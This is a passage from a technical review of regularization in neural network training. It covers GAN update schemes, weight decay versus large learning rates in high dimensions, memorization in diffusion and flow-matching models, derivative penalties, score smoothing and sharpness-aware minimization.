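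The choice of loss also matters. Practitioners often train the generator to minimize $-\log D$ on its images instead of $\log(1-D)$, because this tends to work better. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and Rosca and colleagues found little difference between simultaneous and alternating updates. In *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) derived modified losses for such games. Their interaction term favors smaller gradients for the opponent when a parameter change that helps the opponent also helps the player, as with a shared loss, and larger gradients when it hurts the player. They left experimental tests to future work.

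### Later work on momentum and the order of updates

Momentum amplifies the harm. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (Feng, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) derives the modified losses for simultaneous updates with momentum $\beta$. For runs that move equally fast along the flow, momentum multiplies both the self and interaction terms by $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, the same factor as for the single-loss penalty. In a game dominated by the interaction between the players, this mainly strengthens the push towards larger gradients. Smaller or even negative momentum therefore makes simultaneous training stable over a wider range of learning rates.

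Feng and colleagues also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 using Adam with different momentum settings. Lower momentum and alternating updates both led to smaller gradients on average and better FID. This fits the theory, but the experiment does not show that the smaller gradients caused the better images. The theory also leaves out mini-batch noise and Adam's rescaling of the steps.

Alternating updates also have an advantage in games where each player chooses probabilities for a fixed set of moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) studied the average of all positions along the path, which can approach an equilibrium even when the path keeps circling it. If some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability, $T$ alternating steps at a small constant learning rate reduce the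 error of this average in proportion to $1/T$. Their numerical worst-case bounds suggest that simultaneous steps reduce it only in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

### Penalties in current GANs

Modern GANs mostly rely on a different explicit penalty. *Image Generation Models* (2026) lists two ways to make training converge near the equilibrium: adding noise to the training samples and penalizing the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input image. This gradient measures how strongly the discriminator's output changes with the image. Once the generator matches the data, the gradient should be zero, or it will push the generator away again.

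Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, proved that such a penalty makes their GAN converge near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. Convergence from farther away is harder. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged when they applied the penalty only to real images, but the model produced all 1,000 kinds when they applied it to generated images as well. Their final model, trained without momentum, reached an FID of 2.75 on a standard set of face photographs, compared with 3.78 for the widely used StyleGAN2.

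In the $xy$ game, this penalty counteracts the outward push of the finite step. Suppose all the real data are at zero, the generator outputs the number $x$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by $y$. The input gradient is then $y$, and the penalty adds $\frac\gamma2 y^2$ to the discriminator's loss. The gradient flow, which only circled the equilibrium before, now spirals into it. Simultaneous steps still push outward, but for any $\gamma$ below 2 they converge when the learning rate is less than $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, training converges at a learning rate of 0.4 and diverges at 0.6.

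## Weight decay and large learning rates compared

Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors networks that fit the data with small ones. In one-dimensional regression, a large learning rate also leads to smoother functions and stops a network from fitting noise, without any such penalty. The same holds for some kinds of data with many dimensions, where a large learning rate could therefore replace weight decay. In the worst case, however, it protects far less well against overfitting.

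### The same sum with different weights

For inputs with $d$ dimensions, a network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\phi(w_k\cdot x - b_k) + c,$$

where each $w_k$ is now a vector. A neuron switches on across a plane (strictly, a hyperplane when $d$ is above 3), and the function has a crease there. Its slope changes by $|v_k|\|w_k\|$ at the crease.

Weight decay adds a multiple of $\sum_k (v_k^2 + \|w_k\|^2)$ to the loss. As in one dimension, rescaling a neuron changes this sum but not the function. If $|v_k| = 8$ and $\|w_k\| = 2$, the squares add up to 68, but rescaling both sizes to 4 lowers the sum to 32. In general, the smallest sum that rescaling can give a neuron is $2|v_k|\|w_k\|$. If the penalty leaves out the biases, weight decay therefore penalizes the total size of the creases, $\sum_k |v_k|\|w_k\|$. Theorists use the term "low-norm solutions" for the networks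 that fit the data with the smallest total.

Stability limits a very similar sum. Nacson and colleagues proved that an exact fit where gradient descent can settle satisfies

$$\sum_k |v_k|\|w_k\|\,g_k \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12,$$

as long as no crease passes through a training point. As in one dimension, the weight $g_k$ fades to zero at the edge of the data. If every $g_k$ were 1, the left-hand side would be the total that weight decay penalizes. The bound also limits a weighted integral of $|\Delta f|$, where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinate axes, so it is a direct extension of the one-dimensional bound on roughness.

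Nacson and colleagues fitted a network of 40 neurons to 100 random points in 20 dimensions. At higher learning rates the functions were smoother and the biases were larger, which suggests that the creases had moved away from the centre of the data. When they trained a network on 512 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones, higher learning rates gave better accuracy on new images. They also found that no network with one hidden layer can closely approximate the pyramid $\max(0, 1-\sum_i|x_i|)$ and remain stable at a fixed learning rate, although a network with two hidden layers can. Earlier work had found a similar limit for low-norm networks.

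These results suggested that the benefit of large steps carries over to high dimensions. But stability offers the least protection at the edge of the data, where most of the data can lie in high dimensions.

### A guarantee that weakens with dimension

In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) analysed inputs spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. A crease at distance $t$ from the centre has a weight of order $(1-t)^{d+2}$. At $t = 0.9$, this is 0.001 in one dimension and $10^{-12}$ in ten, while the share of the data farther out than 0.9 rises from 10 per cent to 65 per cent.

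They proved that stable networks generalize, meaning that the gap between training error and expected error on new data goes to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. The guaranteed rate is only $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that in the worst case the gap cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, so much of this slowness is unavoidable. For low-norm solutions, the gap shrinks at about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension.

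With $d = 10$, the lower bound for stable networks is $n^{-2/11}$, so halving it takes $2^{5.5}$, or about 45, times as much data, whereas halving $n^{-1/4}$ takes 16 times as much in any dimension. With $d = 100$, halving the lower bound takes about $1.6\times10^{15}$ times as much data. The lower bound proves a disadvantage only above seven dimensions, since in seven or fewer it falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. A higher learning rate does not help, because the bound is the same at every rate for which such a network can be stable.

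The same rate applies to estimating the true function from noisy labels. Some functions that satisfy the stability limit are so hard to learn that no method, including weight decay, can beat $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ on all of them. Weight decay keeps training away from such functions, so it has an advantage only when the true function is simpler.

### Neural shattering

The weight $g_k$ of a neuron includes, as a factor, the square of the share of the data on which the neuron fires. This factor alone makes a neuron that fires on 1 per cent of the points count 1/2,500 as much as one that fires on half of them. Gradient descent can therefore satisfy the stability limit by moving creases outwards until each neuron fires on very few points, while the network's weights stay large. Together, such neurons divide the data into small pieces and fit each piece separately. Liang and colleagues call this neural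 shattering.

Their lower bound uses functions built from such neurons. Each neuron covers one cap of height $h$ sliced off the ball, rising from 0 at the cut to 1 at the top. Ignoring constants, $h^{-(d-1)/2}$ caps fit on the ball without overlapping, and each contains a fraction $h^{(d+1)/2}$ of the data. Each neuron needs a slope of $1/h$, but this slope is multiplied by $h^{d+2}$ in the sum that stability limits, so the neuron adds only $h^{d+1}$.

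With $d = 10$ and $h = 0.1$, there are about 32,000 caps. Their neurons add about 320,000 to the total that weight decay penalizes, but only about 0.0000003 to the sum that stability limits. Flipping the sign of any neuron gives a different function with the same totals, so only examples in the caps can reveal the signs. Having one in each cap takes about $h^{-(d+1)/2}$ examples, here roughly 300,000. With fewer, many signs remain unknown and the mean squared error stays at order $h$. Solving for $h$ in terms of $n$ gives the lower bound, an error of order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$.

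This argument shows that harmful stable solutions exist, but gradient descent might never find them. To check, Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 points from the ten-dimensional ball. The true function was linear with slope 1, and the labels had Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around its limit of 2.2, neurons fired on at most about 10 per cent of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, all neurons stayed active and the error was about 0.055.

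The paper labels both numbers as training errors, but they make sense only as errors against the noise-free function at the training inputs. An error close to the noise variance of 1 then means that the network reproduced the noise. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of about 0.083. Large steps alone gave about 13 times that error, while weight decay gave an error only moderately below it.

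The two runs also differ in learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of weight decay. In one five-dimensional test, large steps did worse than small ones, so the lower learning rate may explain part of the difference. Other runs used 32 to 512 points in one to five dimensions. In five dimensions, the trend with large steps implies that 16 times as much data cuts the error by about a quarter, while the cut with weight decay and a lower learning rate is at least three quarters.

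### Data that resist shattering

Real data rarely fill a ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) examines which distributions allow shattering. The analysis uses the depth of a point, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. A crease through a deep point always has many data points on both sides, so stability strongly restricts it. A crease near shallow points can separate a few of them from the rest while adding almost no sharpness.

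Data on the surface of a sphere are the worst case, because a plane can separate any single point from all the others. With one neuron per point, a network can fit any labels of size up to $D$ with a sharpness of at most

$$1 + \frac{D^2+2}{n}.$$

For 1,000 points and labels between −3 and 3, this is 1.011, so the fit is stable at learning rates up to about 1.98. Fitting noisy labels exactly in one dimension requires a sharpness of order $n^2$, but on a sphere more data can make an exact fit flatter.

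Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much of the data lies near the surface. Liang and colleagues considered round distributions in which a fraction of the data of order $\varepsilon^\alpha$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the surface, and derived a lower bound on the gap of order $n^{-2\alpha/(d-1+2\alpha)}$. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about 65,000 times as much data for $\alpha = 0.3$, 45 times for $\alpha = 1$ and less than four times for $\alpha = 5$.

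Stability limits overfitting much better when the data lie on a few lines or other flat, low-dimensional pieces. A line crosses a crease at only one point, however many dimensions surround it, so fitting the data on each line resembles one-dimensional regression. If the pieces have $m$ dimensions, the generalization gap for stable networks shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, whatever the surrounding dimension. The bound is better for describing this trend than for estimating the actual error, because with 20 lines it contains a factor of $20^4 = 160{,}000$, which makes it too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes.

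In experiments in 50 dimensions with a label noise variance of 1, the same network and training recipe gave an error against the true function of 1.02 for data on a sphere and 0.07 for data on 20 lines. Most neurons fired on less than 10 per cent of the sphere data, while many fired on 10 to 40 per cent of the line data. In another test, with 30,000 inputs, gradient descent quickly fit the noise when the inputs were Gaussian but avoided overfitting for tens of thousands of steps on MNIST digits. This may be why Nacson and colleagues saw a benefit from large steps on handwritten digits.

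A large learning rate can therefore partly replace weight decay when the data have strong low-dimensional structure. Both sets of theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and neither covers Adam.

### What low-norm diffusion models generate

In regression, weight decay rules out shattered solutions that a large learning rate allows. For diffusion models, *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (Zeno, Manor and colleagues, 2025) works out what a low-norm solution generates. Its networks have one hidden layer and learn to denoise points at low noise levels. Each training point has a fixed set of noisy copies, so many functions can fit the data exactly. The paper studies the exact fit with the smallest weights.

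Suppose the training points are the origin and a set of points at right angles to one another, such as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the low-norm denoiser at a fixed low noise level, the stable end points are all the sums of distinct training points. Here they are the three training points and (1, 1), which form the corners of a square. In more dimensions they are the corners of a box. A full sampler lowers the noise as it runs and may finish before it reaches a corner, in which case it ends elsewhere on the boundary of the box.

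Small weights do not stop a model from reproducing its training points. Zeno and colleagues prove that if a denoiser maps a small ball around each training point to that point, the training points are stable end points whatever the size of the weights. The low-norm solution adds other stable points. In an experiment with 31 training points in 30 dimensions, 429 of the 435 sums of two nonzero training points were stable. When they trained with Adam, the full sampler produced such sums only with weight decay. Without it, every sample was a training point or another point on the boundary.

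Zeno and colleagues regard the sums as a form of generalization because each one combines training points in a way absent from the data. The fidelity of these sums is doubtful, however, since adding the pixels of two unrelated photographs seldom makes a plausible photograph. In deeper networks, sums in later layers could correspond to more meaningful combinations. The paper does not compare learning rates.

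### Weight decay and copying in image models

Gu and colleagues measured the effect of weight decay on copying directly. They trained diffusion models on 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40,000 epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 512. The table gives the highest share of copies reached during training.

| Weight decay | Copies with 1,000 images | Copies with 2,000 images |
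|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.09% | 60.93% |
| 0.001 | 92.11% | 58.39% |
| 0.01 | 89.07% | 35.88% |
| 0.05 | 13.79% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1.33% | 0.00% |

Weak weight decay had almost no effect on copying, but strong weight decay nearly eliminated it. Less weight decay was enough on the larger data set. These copy rates do not measure whether the images remained good. Standard recipes for diffusion models set weight decay to zero, as Gu and colleagues did in their other experiments, so weight decay does not explain why models trained this way rarely copy.

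The two-parameter example from the discussion of training time shows how a penalty can have this effect. There, $u$ stood for broad structure and $v$, with a curvature of only 0.001, for the details of one image, and every stable learning rate led to $u = v = 1$. Adding $\tfrac12\lambda(u^2+v^2)$ to the loss moves the minimum to

$$u = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad v = \frac{0.001}{0.001+\lambda}.$$

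At $\lambda = 0.00001$, both $u$ and $v$ stay within 1 per cent of their old values. At $\lambda = 0.01$, $u$ is still 0.99 but $v$ has fallen to 0.09. Weight decay can therefore remove the details while keeping the broad structure, however long training lasts, because the penalty changes the minimum itself. A large learning rate can only affect whether and how training reaches the minimum.

Most other training choices had smaller effects. Averaging the weights over training steps, which strongly affects image quality, changed the share of copies by only a few percentage points. The design of the network mattered more. Making the network 2.5 times wider raised the number of training images at which it still produced 90 per cent copies from about 1,000 to about 5,000. Adding depth first increased copying and then reduced it. When trained on the same 1,000 images, one common U-Net design produced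 over 90 per cent copies and another only about 45 per cent.

Restricting how far the weights can move also reduced copying. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 images with class names as prompts. When they updated all the weights, 46.89 per cent of the generated images were copies. With LoRA, which limits each update to a low-rank matrix, the share was 8.77 per cent at rank 1,024 and zero at rank 16.

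### Whether the contrast carries over to diffusion

The box example suggests that large steps have the same weakness in diffusion models as in regression. In the low-norm denoiser, two neurons handle each nonzero training point. At low noise, each pair fires almost only on the noisy copies of its point, which are about $1/n$ of the data, as in neural shattering. The loss averages over all $n$ training points, so each pair adds only about $1/n$ to the sharpness. By a rough calculation, with training points of length 1 and the loss scaled as in regression, the sharpness of this exact fit is close to 1 when $n$ is large, mostly because of the output bias. Gradient descent could then settle there at learning rates up to almost 2, even though the model can copy every training point.

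The result depends on whether the network predicts the clean point or the score. If it predicts the score, the contribution of these neurons grows by a factor of about $1/\sigma^2$, and learning rates above order $n\sigma^2$ would rule out this fit. The one-dimensional theorem of Wu and colleagues has a threshold of order $\sigma^2/(n^2\Delta)$, which is far lower for large $n$. In high dimensions, the learning rate may therefore have to be much larger before stability rules out an exact fit. This estimate applies only to training points at right angles to each other and a network with one hidden layer.

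Higher dimension can, however, reduce copying by diffusion models. When Gu and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8 pixels, the largest training set at which 90 per cent of the model's outputs were still copies grew from about 1,000 to about 8,000 images. Although more dimensions may make an exact fit flatter, they also seem to make it harder to learn.

None of these papers directly compares weight decay with the learning rate on a diffusion model. Gu and colleagues changed the learning rate only in proportion to the batch size. When they raised the batch size from 128 to 896 and the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00035, the share of copies rose from 89.5 to 92.8 per cent with 1,000 images and from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent with 2,000. They fixed the number of epochs, so the learning rate times the number of steps stayed the same. A learning rate seven times as high thus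 showed no sign of reducing copying, although with Adam this product is only a rough measure of progress, and the larger batches may have had their own effect.

A direct comparison would require training the same model at every combination of several learning rates and weight decay strengths. It would also require measuring how much the trained models copy their training images at equal image quality.

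## Derivative penalties and sharpness-aware training in diffusion and flow models

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights and changes the learned function only indirectly. Two other explicit regularizers, derivative penalties and sharpness-aware training, come closer to what a large learning rate does. A derivative penalty limits how strongly the learned function can vary, and sharpness-aware training moves the parameters toward regions where the loss is flat. In the one-dimensional theory, a large learning rate has both effects, because limiting sharpness also limits how much the learned function can bend. The explicit regularizers let researchers study each effect separately.

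### Flow matching and its instability near the data

Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, study derivative penalties in a close relative of diffusion. Flow matching pairs a random noise vector $z$ with a data point $y$ and joins them by a straight line,

$$x_t = (1-t)z + ty.$$

The model learns to predict the velocity along the line, $y - z$, from the position $x_t$ and the time $t$. Many lines pass through the same position, so a squared-error fit converges to their average velocity,

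$$v(x,t) = \mathbb{E}[y - z \mid x_t = x] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_t = x] - x}{1-t}.$$

Sampling starts from noise and follows this velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ without adding more noise. In the notation for diffusion models, the noise level is $1-t$ and the shrinking factor is $t$.

With a finite training set, the exact minimizer of the loss replaces the expected data point with a weighted average of the training points, using the same weights as the empirical optimal score. Late in the flow, the nearest training point $x_i$ has almost all the weight, so the velocity is approximately $(x_i - x)/(1-t)$, the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. A sample moving at this velocity arrives exactly at $x_i$.

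Dividing by $1-t$ makes the problem unstable. If a training point moves by 0.001, the velocity near it changes by 0.1 at $t = 0.99$ and by 10 at $t = 0.9999$. Ruthotto and Treister therefore call the problem ill posed, meaning that a tiny change in the data can greatly change the solution. They interpret copying as a symptom of this instability.

### Penalizing the derivatives

Their remedy is to add a penalty on the derivatives of the velocity. At each time $t$, the penalized velocity $u$ minimizes

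$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|u(x_t) - v_N(x_t)\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda(t)}{2}\int \|\nabla^k u(x)\|^2\,dx,$$

where $v_N$ is the exact copying velocity and the expectation runs over noisy training points. The integral covers a box that contains all the data. The order $k$ determines what the penalty measures. For $k=0$ it measures the size of the velocity, for $k=1$ its slopes and for $k=2$ its second derivatives, which are zero when the velocity is a straight-line function of position.

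Whether the penalty prevents copying depends on $k$ and on the dimension $D$ of the data. Consider a bump of height 1 and width $\varepsilon$. Its $k$-th derivatives are of order $\varepsilon^{-k}$, so their squares are of order $\varepsilon^{-2k}$, and the bump occupies a volume of order $\varepsilon^D$. The penalty for it is therefore of order

$$\varepsilon^{D-2k}.$$

When $k=2$, halving the bump's width multiplies its penalty by four if $D=2$ and divides it by four if $D=6$.

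Near the end of the flow, the noisy training points form separate clusters of width proportional to $1-t$. A velocity can copy the data by following the exact solution inside each cluster and falling to zero between clusters, like a set of narrow bumps. If $2k < D$, the penalty on these bumps goes to zero, and Ruthotto and Treister prove that the penalized velocity approaches the copying one for any bounded $\lambda(t)$. If $2k > D$, the penalty grows without limit, and the velocity cannot follow the steep slopes inside the clusters.

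In the second case they also prove that the penalized velocity is stable, meaning that small changes to the training points change it only slightly, with the same guarantee at every time. With $k=2$ in up to three dimensions, zero-centred noise and no other penalty, the velocity approaches $x$ as $t$ goes to 1. The true velocity has the same limit wherever the data density is smooth and positive. When $t$ is near 1, $x_t$ is almost equal to $y$ and carries almost no information about $z$, so the average of $y - z$ given $x_t = x$ approaches $x$.

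The theorem requires the training points to be in general position, which for $k=2$ means that they do not all lie on one line in the plane, or on one plane in three dimensions. This condition is needed because, with a single training point, the velocity that reproduces it is a linear function of $x$, so its second derivatives are zero and the penalty has no effect.

The condition $2k > D$ rules out a direct application to images. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3 = 3072$ numbers, so the penalty would have to act on derivatives of order 1537 or higher. Lower orders might work if the strength $\lambda(t)$ grows fast enough near the data, but the theorems do not cover that case.

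### Why a penalty on size fails

In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues considered a penalty on the size of the score, along with early stopping and networks with too few parameters to fit the exact solution. As Ruthotto and Treister summarize it, this penalty can avoid copying the training data if its strength grows as the noise vanishes, because the score then stays bounded. However, the penalty also pulls the score towards zero, and a sampler with zero score leaves samples in their starting distribution.

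In flow matching, the effect of a size penalty has a simple formula. Without derivatives in the penalty, each position is a separate problem, and its solution is

$$u = \frac{\rho_N}{\rho_N + \lambda}\,v_N,$$

where $\rho_N$ is the density of the noisy training points. The penalty only slows the copying velocity down. As the clusters shrink, the density inside them rises and the factor approaches 1. For one of 100 well-separated points on a line, with $\lambda = 1$, the factor at the centre of the cluster is about 0.29 at $t = 0.99$ and 0.98 at $t = 0.9999$. The penalty therefore fades just where the copying becomes exact.

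$\lambda$ has to grow at least as fast as $(1-t)^{-D}$ to keep its effect. The velocity then stays bounded, but Ruthotto and Treister's bound shows that a penalty strong enough to make the velocity small also keeps the samples close to the noise they started from. A derivative penalty carries information from a training point to the space around it, which a size penalty cannot do.

### Six test densities

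Ruthotto and Treister tested these penalties on two one-dimensional and four two-dimensional densities, with 100, 1,000 or 3,000 training points. They represented the velocity by splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials on a grid, and solved for the minimum directly, so the results do not depend on a network or on how it was trained.

To choose the strength of the penalty, they fit the velocity at each of 49 times to 80 per cent of the training points with a range of strengths, and kept the strength with the lowest loss on the other 20 per cent. They then refit the velocity to all the points. With 1,000 points, this rule gave errors within 0.01 of those from a rule that used the true velocity.

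The comparison method was a kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. Stopping the exact copying flow at time $t$ and dividing the result by $t$ gives a kernel density estimate with bumps of width $(1-t)/t$, so the comparison also tests whether the penalty is better than stopping the sampler early.

The error measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A model that only copies its training points always scores 1. The table gives the errors with 1,000 training points. For each target, Ruthotto and Treister used the true density to pick the best of several kernel estimates, which favors the kernel column.

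| Target | Second-derivative penalty | First-derivative penalty | Size penalty | Best kernel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three peaks (1D) | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.241 | 0.043 |
| Broad and narrow peak (1D) | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.230 | 0.061 |
| Noisy circle (2D) | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.523 | 0.126 |
| Checkerboard (2D) | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.779 | 0.203 |
| Two spirals (2D) | 0.207 | 0.263 | 0.602 | 0.268 |
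| Eight Gaussians (2D) | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.620 | 0.119 |

The second-derivative penalty did clearly better than the kernel estimates on the circle and the spirals, where the data lie near a curve, and about as well or slightly worse elsewhere. In two dimensions, the size penalty produced isolated peaks 13 to 140 times as high as the true density's maximum.

A coarse grid can also prevent copying, because it cannot represent narrow clusters. To rule out this explanation, Ruthotto and Treister refined the grid. On the noisy circle with practically no penalty, the error rose from 0.377 with 64 cells per side to 0.997 with 512. With the second-derivative penalty, the error stayed between 0.084 and 0.086. In the unpenalized runs, limited capacity acted as an implicit regularizer, and this effect disappeared as the model grew.

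The results also supported the stability theorem. Moving each of 100 training points on a line by 0.0001 changed the distribution generated by the exact velocity by 0.98 in total variation. With the second-derivative penalty at fixed strength, the change was about 0.00016. The 0.98 overstates the difference, because the samples moved by only about 0.0001 and total variation treats two sets of separate spikes as completely different however close they are.

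These experiments show that a penalty on the function can prevent copying and preserve fidelity without relying on the optimizer. They cover at most two dimensions, and it is not known whether the stability persists when a trained network replaces the spline grid.

### Smoothing the target instead

Another way to avoid the copying solution is to change what the network learns. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* makes the weights in the empirical score more even by dividing their exponents by a temperature $T$ above 1, which reduces the weight of the nearest training point relative to the others.

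In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, the best guess of the clean point was almost 1 at $y = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. With a temperature of $T = 10$, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the guess is 0.46. With $T = 100$, the guess is 0.05, close to the average of the data set. Too high a temperature therefore produces blends that may not resemble real data.

In practice, the researchers raised the temperature only at low noise and averaged over the 30 or 100 nearest training images. They also tried removing the noise level from the network's inputs, which also makes the weights more even. A standard model trained on images of 1,000 pet cats and 200 caracals copied its training images. Both changes led to new images, such as a grey cat with a caracal's face and short ears.

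On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, smoothing slightly lowered image quality in most settings. The standard model had an FID of 6.49, compared with 7.33 without the noise input and about 8 with temperature smoothing. The choice of neighbours mattered much more. At a high temperature with 100 neighbours, FID was 50.81 using distance between pixels and 7.96 using distance between features from an image classifier. The average of images with similar pixels apparently becomes unrealistic sooner than the average of images with similar features.

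The paper uses the ratio of FID on test images to FID on training images as a sign of generalization. This is weak evidence, because Marion and Wu found that distances to the two sets stay almost equal even while a model begins to copy training images. The animal photographs are better evidence of novelty, though the set is small.

The same work also measured how far apart two nearby noisy points move in one sampling step. At low noise, points midway between two training images separate quickly with the exact score. They separate much less with a trained network, about as much as with a temperature-smoothed score. Networks evidently smooth the score even without an explicit smoothing method, but the measurement does not show whether the learning rate, the architecture or the length of training is responsible.

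### How this differs from the learning-rate limit

The limit that Wu and colleagues derived from the learning rate also constrains second derivatives. For a small network in one dimension, it bounds the integral of $|s''|$ with a data-dependent weight. Ruthotto and Treister instead penalize the integral of the squared second derivative over the whole box.

Squaring the second derivative makes the penalty larger for sharper bends. If a slope changes by 2 at a constant rate over an interval of width $w$, the integral of $|f''|$ is 2 for any width, but the integral of its square is $4/w$, which is 40 for a width of 0.1 and 400 for a width of 0.01. The learning rate limits the total amount of bending but allows sharp corners, while the penalty spreads each bend out. A ReLU network with even one corner would have an infinite penalty, so an exact penalty of this kind needs a network with smooth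 activations.

The learning-rate limit is strictest near the centre of the data and has no effect outside them, while the derivative penalty applies equally everywhere in the box. Ruthotto and Treister mention a third version, by Chen, that minimizes the total bend of a one-dimensional score subject to a limit on the training loss. Chen proposed it as an account of how networks behave, and it resembles the learning-rate limit without the data-dependent weight.

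A learning rate also applies one strength to all noise levels. In Ruthotto and Treister's experiments, a constant strength increased the error by 3 to 38 per cent in two dimensions compared with choosing the strength separately at each time. On the noisy circle, the strength that worked best on held-out data before $t = 0.9$ was usually less than a tenth of the late strength. A limit strict enough to prevent copying at low noise may therefore smooth too much at high noise. The comparison is only an analogy, since the learning rate does not act as a constant $\lambda$, but it suggests a drawback of relying on a single number.

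The penalty differs from a learning rate mainly in that it moves the minimum, as weight decay does, so a longer or more exact fit does not bring copying back.

The derivative penalty and the stability limit both weaken in high dimensions. The derivative penalty does not prevent narrow bumps when $2k<D$, and the stability limit similarly does not constrain neurons at the edge of the data.

### Searching for flat parameters

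Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) restrains the loss surface directly. It looks for parameters $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimizing the worst loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|p\|\le\rho} L(w+p).$$

Each step first moves uphill by $\rho$ along the gradient, then computes a second gradient there and applies it from the original position:

$$\hat w = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L(\hat w).$$

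To first order, the worst loss in the neighbourhood is

$$L + \rho\,\|\nabla L\|.$$

This resembles the modified loss of gradient descent, $L + \frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2$, but the norm is not squared and a separate parameter, $\rho$, sets the penalty's strength. At $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the SAM term is larger than the gradient descent penalty when the gradient norm is below 4,000.

The exact SAM objective also penalizes sharpness at a minimum, which neither first-order formula does. For the valley $L = \frac12Sx^2$, the worst loss within distance $\rho$ is

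$$\tfrac12Sx^2 + \rho S|x| + \tfrac12S\rho^2.$$

At the bottom of a valley, only the last term remains. With $\rho = 0.1$, it is 0.005 in the flat valley with $S = 1$ and 0.15 in the sharp one with $S = 30$. SAM is therefore biased toward the flat valley even if both have the same minimum loss and gradient descent is stable in both.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, applied SAM to ADM, a standard U-Net diffusion model. They trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, LSUN photographs of towers and FFHQ photographs of faces. For comparison, they also averaged the weights over training steps, using either an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives recent weights more influence, or stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a plain average over the last part of training.

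Lee and colleagues measured flatness by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights and recording the loss. On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered this loss from 0.097 to 0.063, while weight averaging left it almost unchanged at 0.099. The ordinary models were already so flat that the $\rho$ values typically used for classifiers had almost no effect, and SAM needed a much larger $\rho$. Lee and colleagues suspect that the ordinary models are this flat because they are trained on many noise levels.

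The table shows FID with 20 sampling steps, where lower is better. The 8-bit column shows FID after rounding the trained weights from 32 bits to 8, without further training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | LSUN Tower | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.47 | 48.02 | 36.65 | 30.81 |
| EMA | 10.63 | 20.65 | 7.87 | 19.03 |
| SAM | 9.01 | 8.94 | 16.02 | 31.89 |
| SAM and EMA | 7.00 | 7.20 | 6.66 | 21.48 |

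The clearest benefit of SAM is robustness to rounding. Rounding moves every weight a little, so it should be harmless when the loss is flat, and it was harmless with SAM. The effect on sample quality is less consistent. SAM improved quality greatly on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on FFHQ, both alone and combined with EMA. With 100 sampling steps, SAM combined with SWA had the best FID on all three data sets, but the gain over SWA alone was large only on CIFAR-10 (2.96 against 3.78). On FFHQ, SAM alone raised FID from 7.53 to 12.43.

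Weight averaging improved FID on every data set without making the model flatter by this measure, so flatness is not the only way to get better samples. The comparison also favors SAM in one respect, because all runs on a data set had the same number of steps and each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one.

Lee and colleagues theorize that changing the weights is equivalent to changing the data distribution, so a flat model tolerates errors that build up during sampling. SAM reduced this build-up on CIFAR-10, but the theorem adds little support for the theory. It gives an upper limit on how large a change the model tolerates, which does not guarantee that the model tolerates any. It also uses a random-feature network, in which no minimum is flatter than another.

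They did not measure memorization, and FID cannot detect it. SAM might make copying less likely if the copying solution is very sharp, as in the one-dimensional theory. But exact fits can be flat in high dimensions. For example, the fit to mutually orthogonal training points has a sharpness of about 1, so SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ would add a penalty of only about 0.005.

### The same function with a different sharpness

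Rescaling a ReLU network changes its sharpness but not its function. This objection, which came up in one-dimensional regression, also applies to deep networks, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Rescaling can make the sharpness arbitrarily large, so a sharp minimum need not be a bad one.

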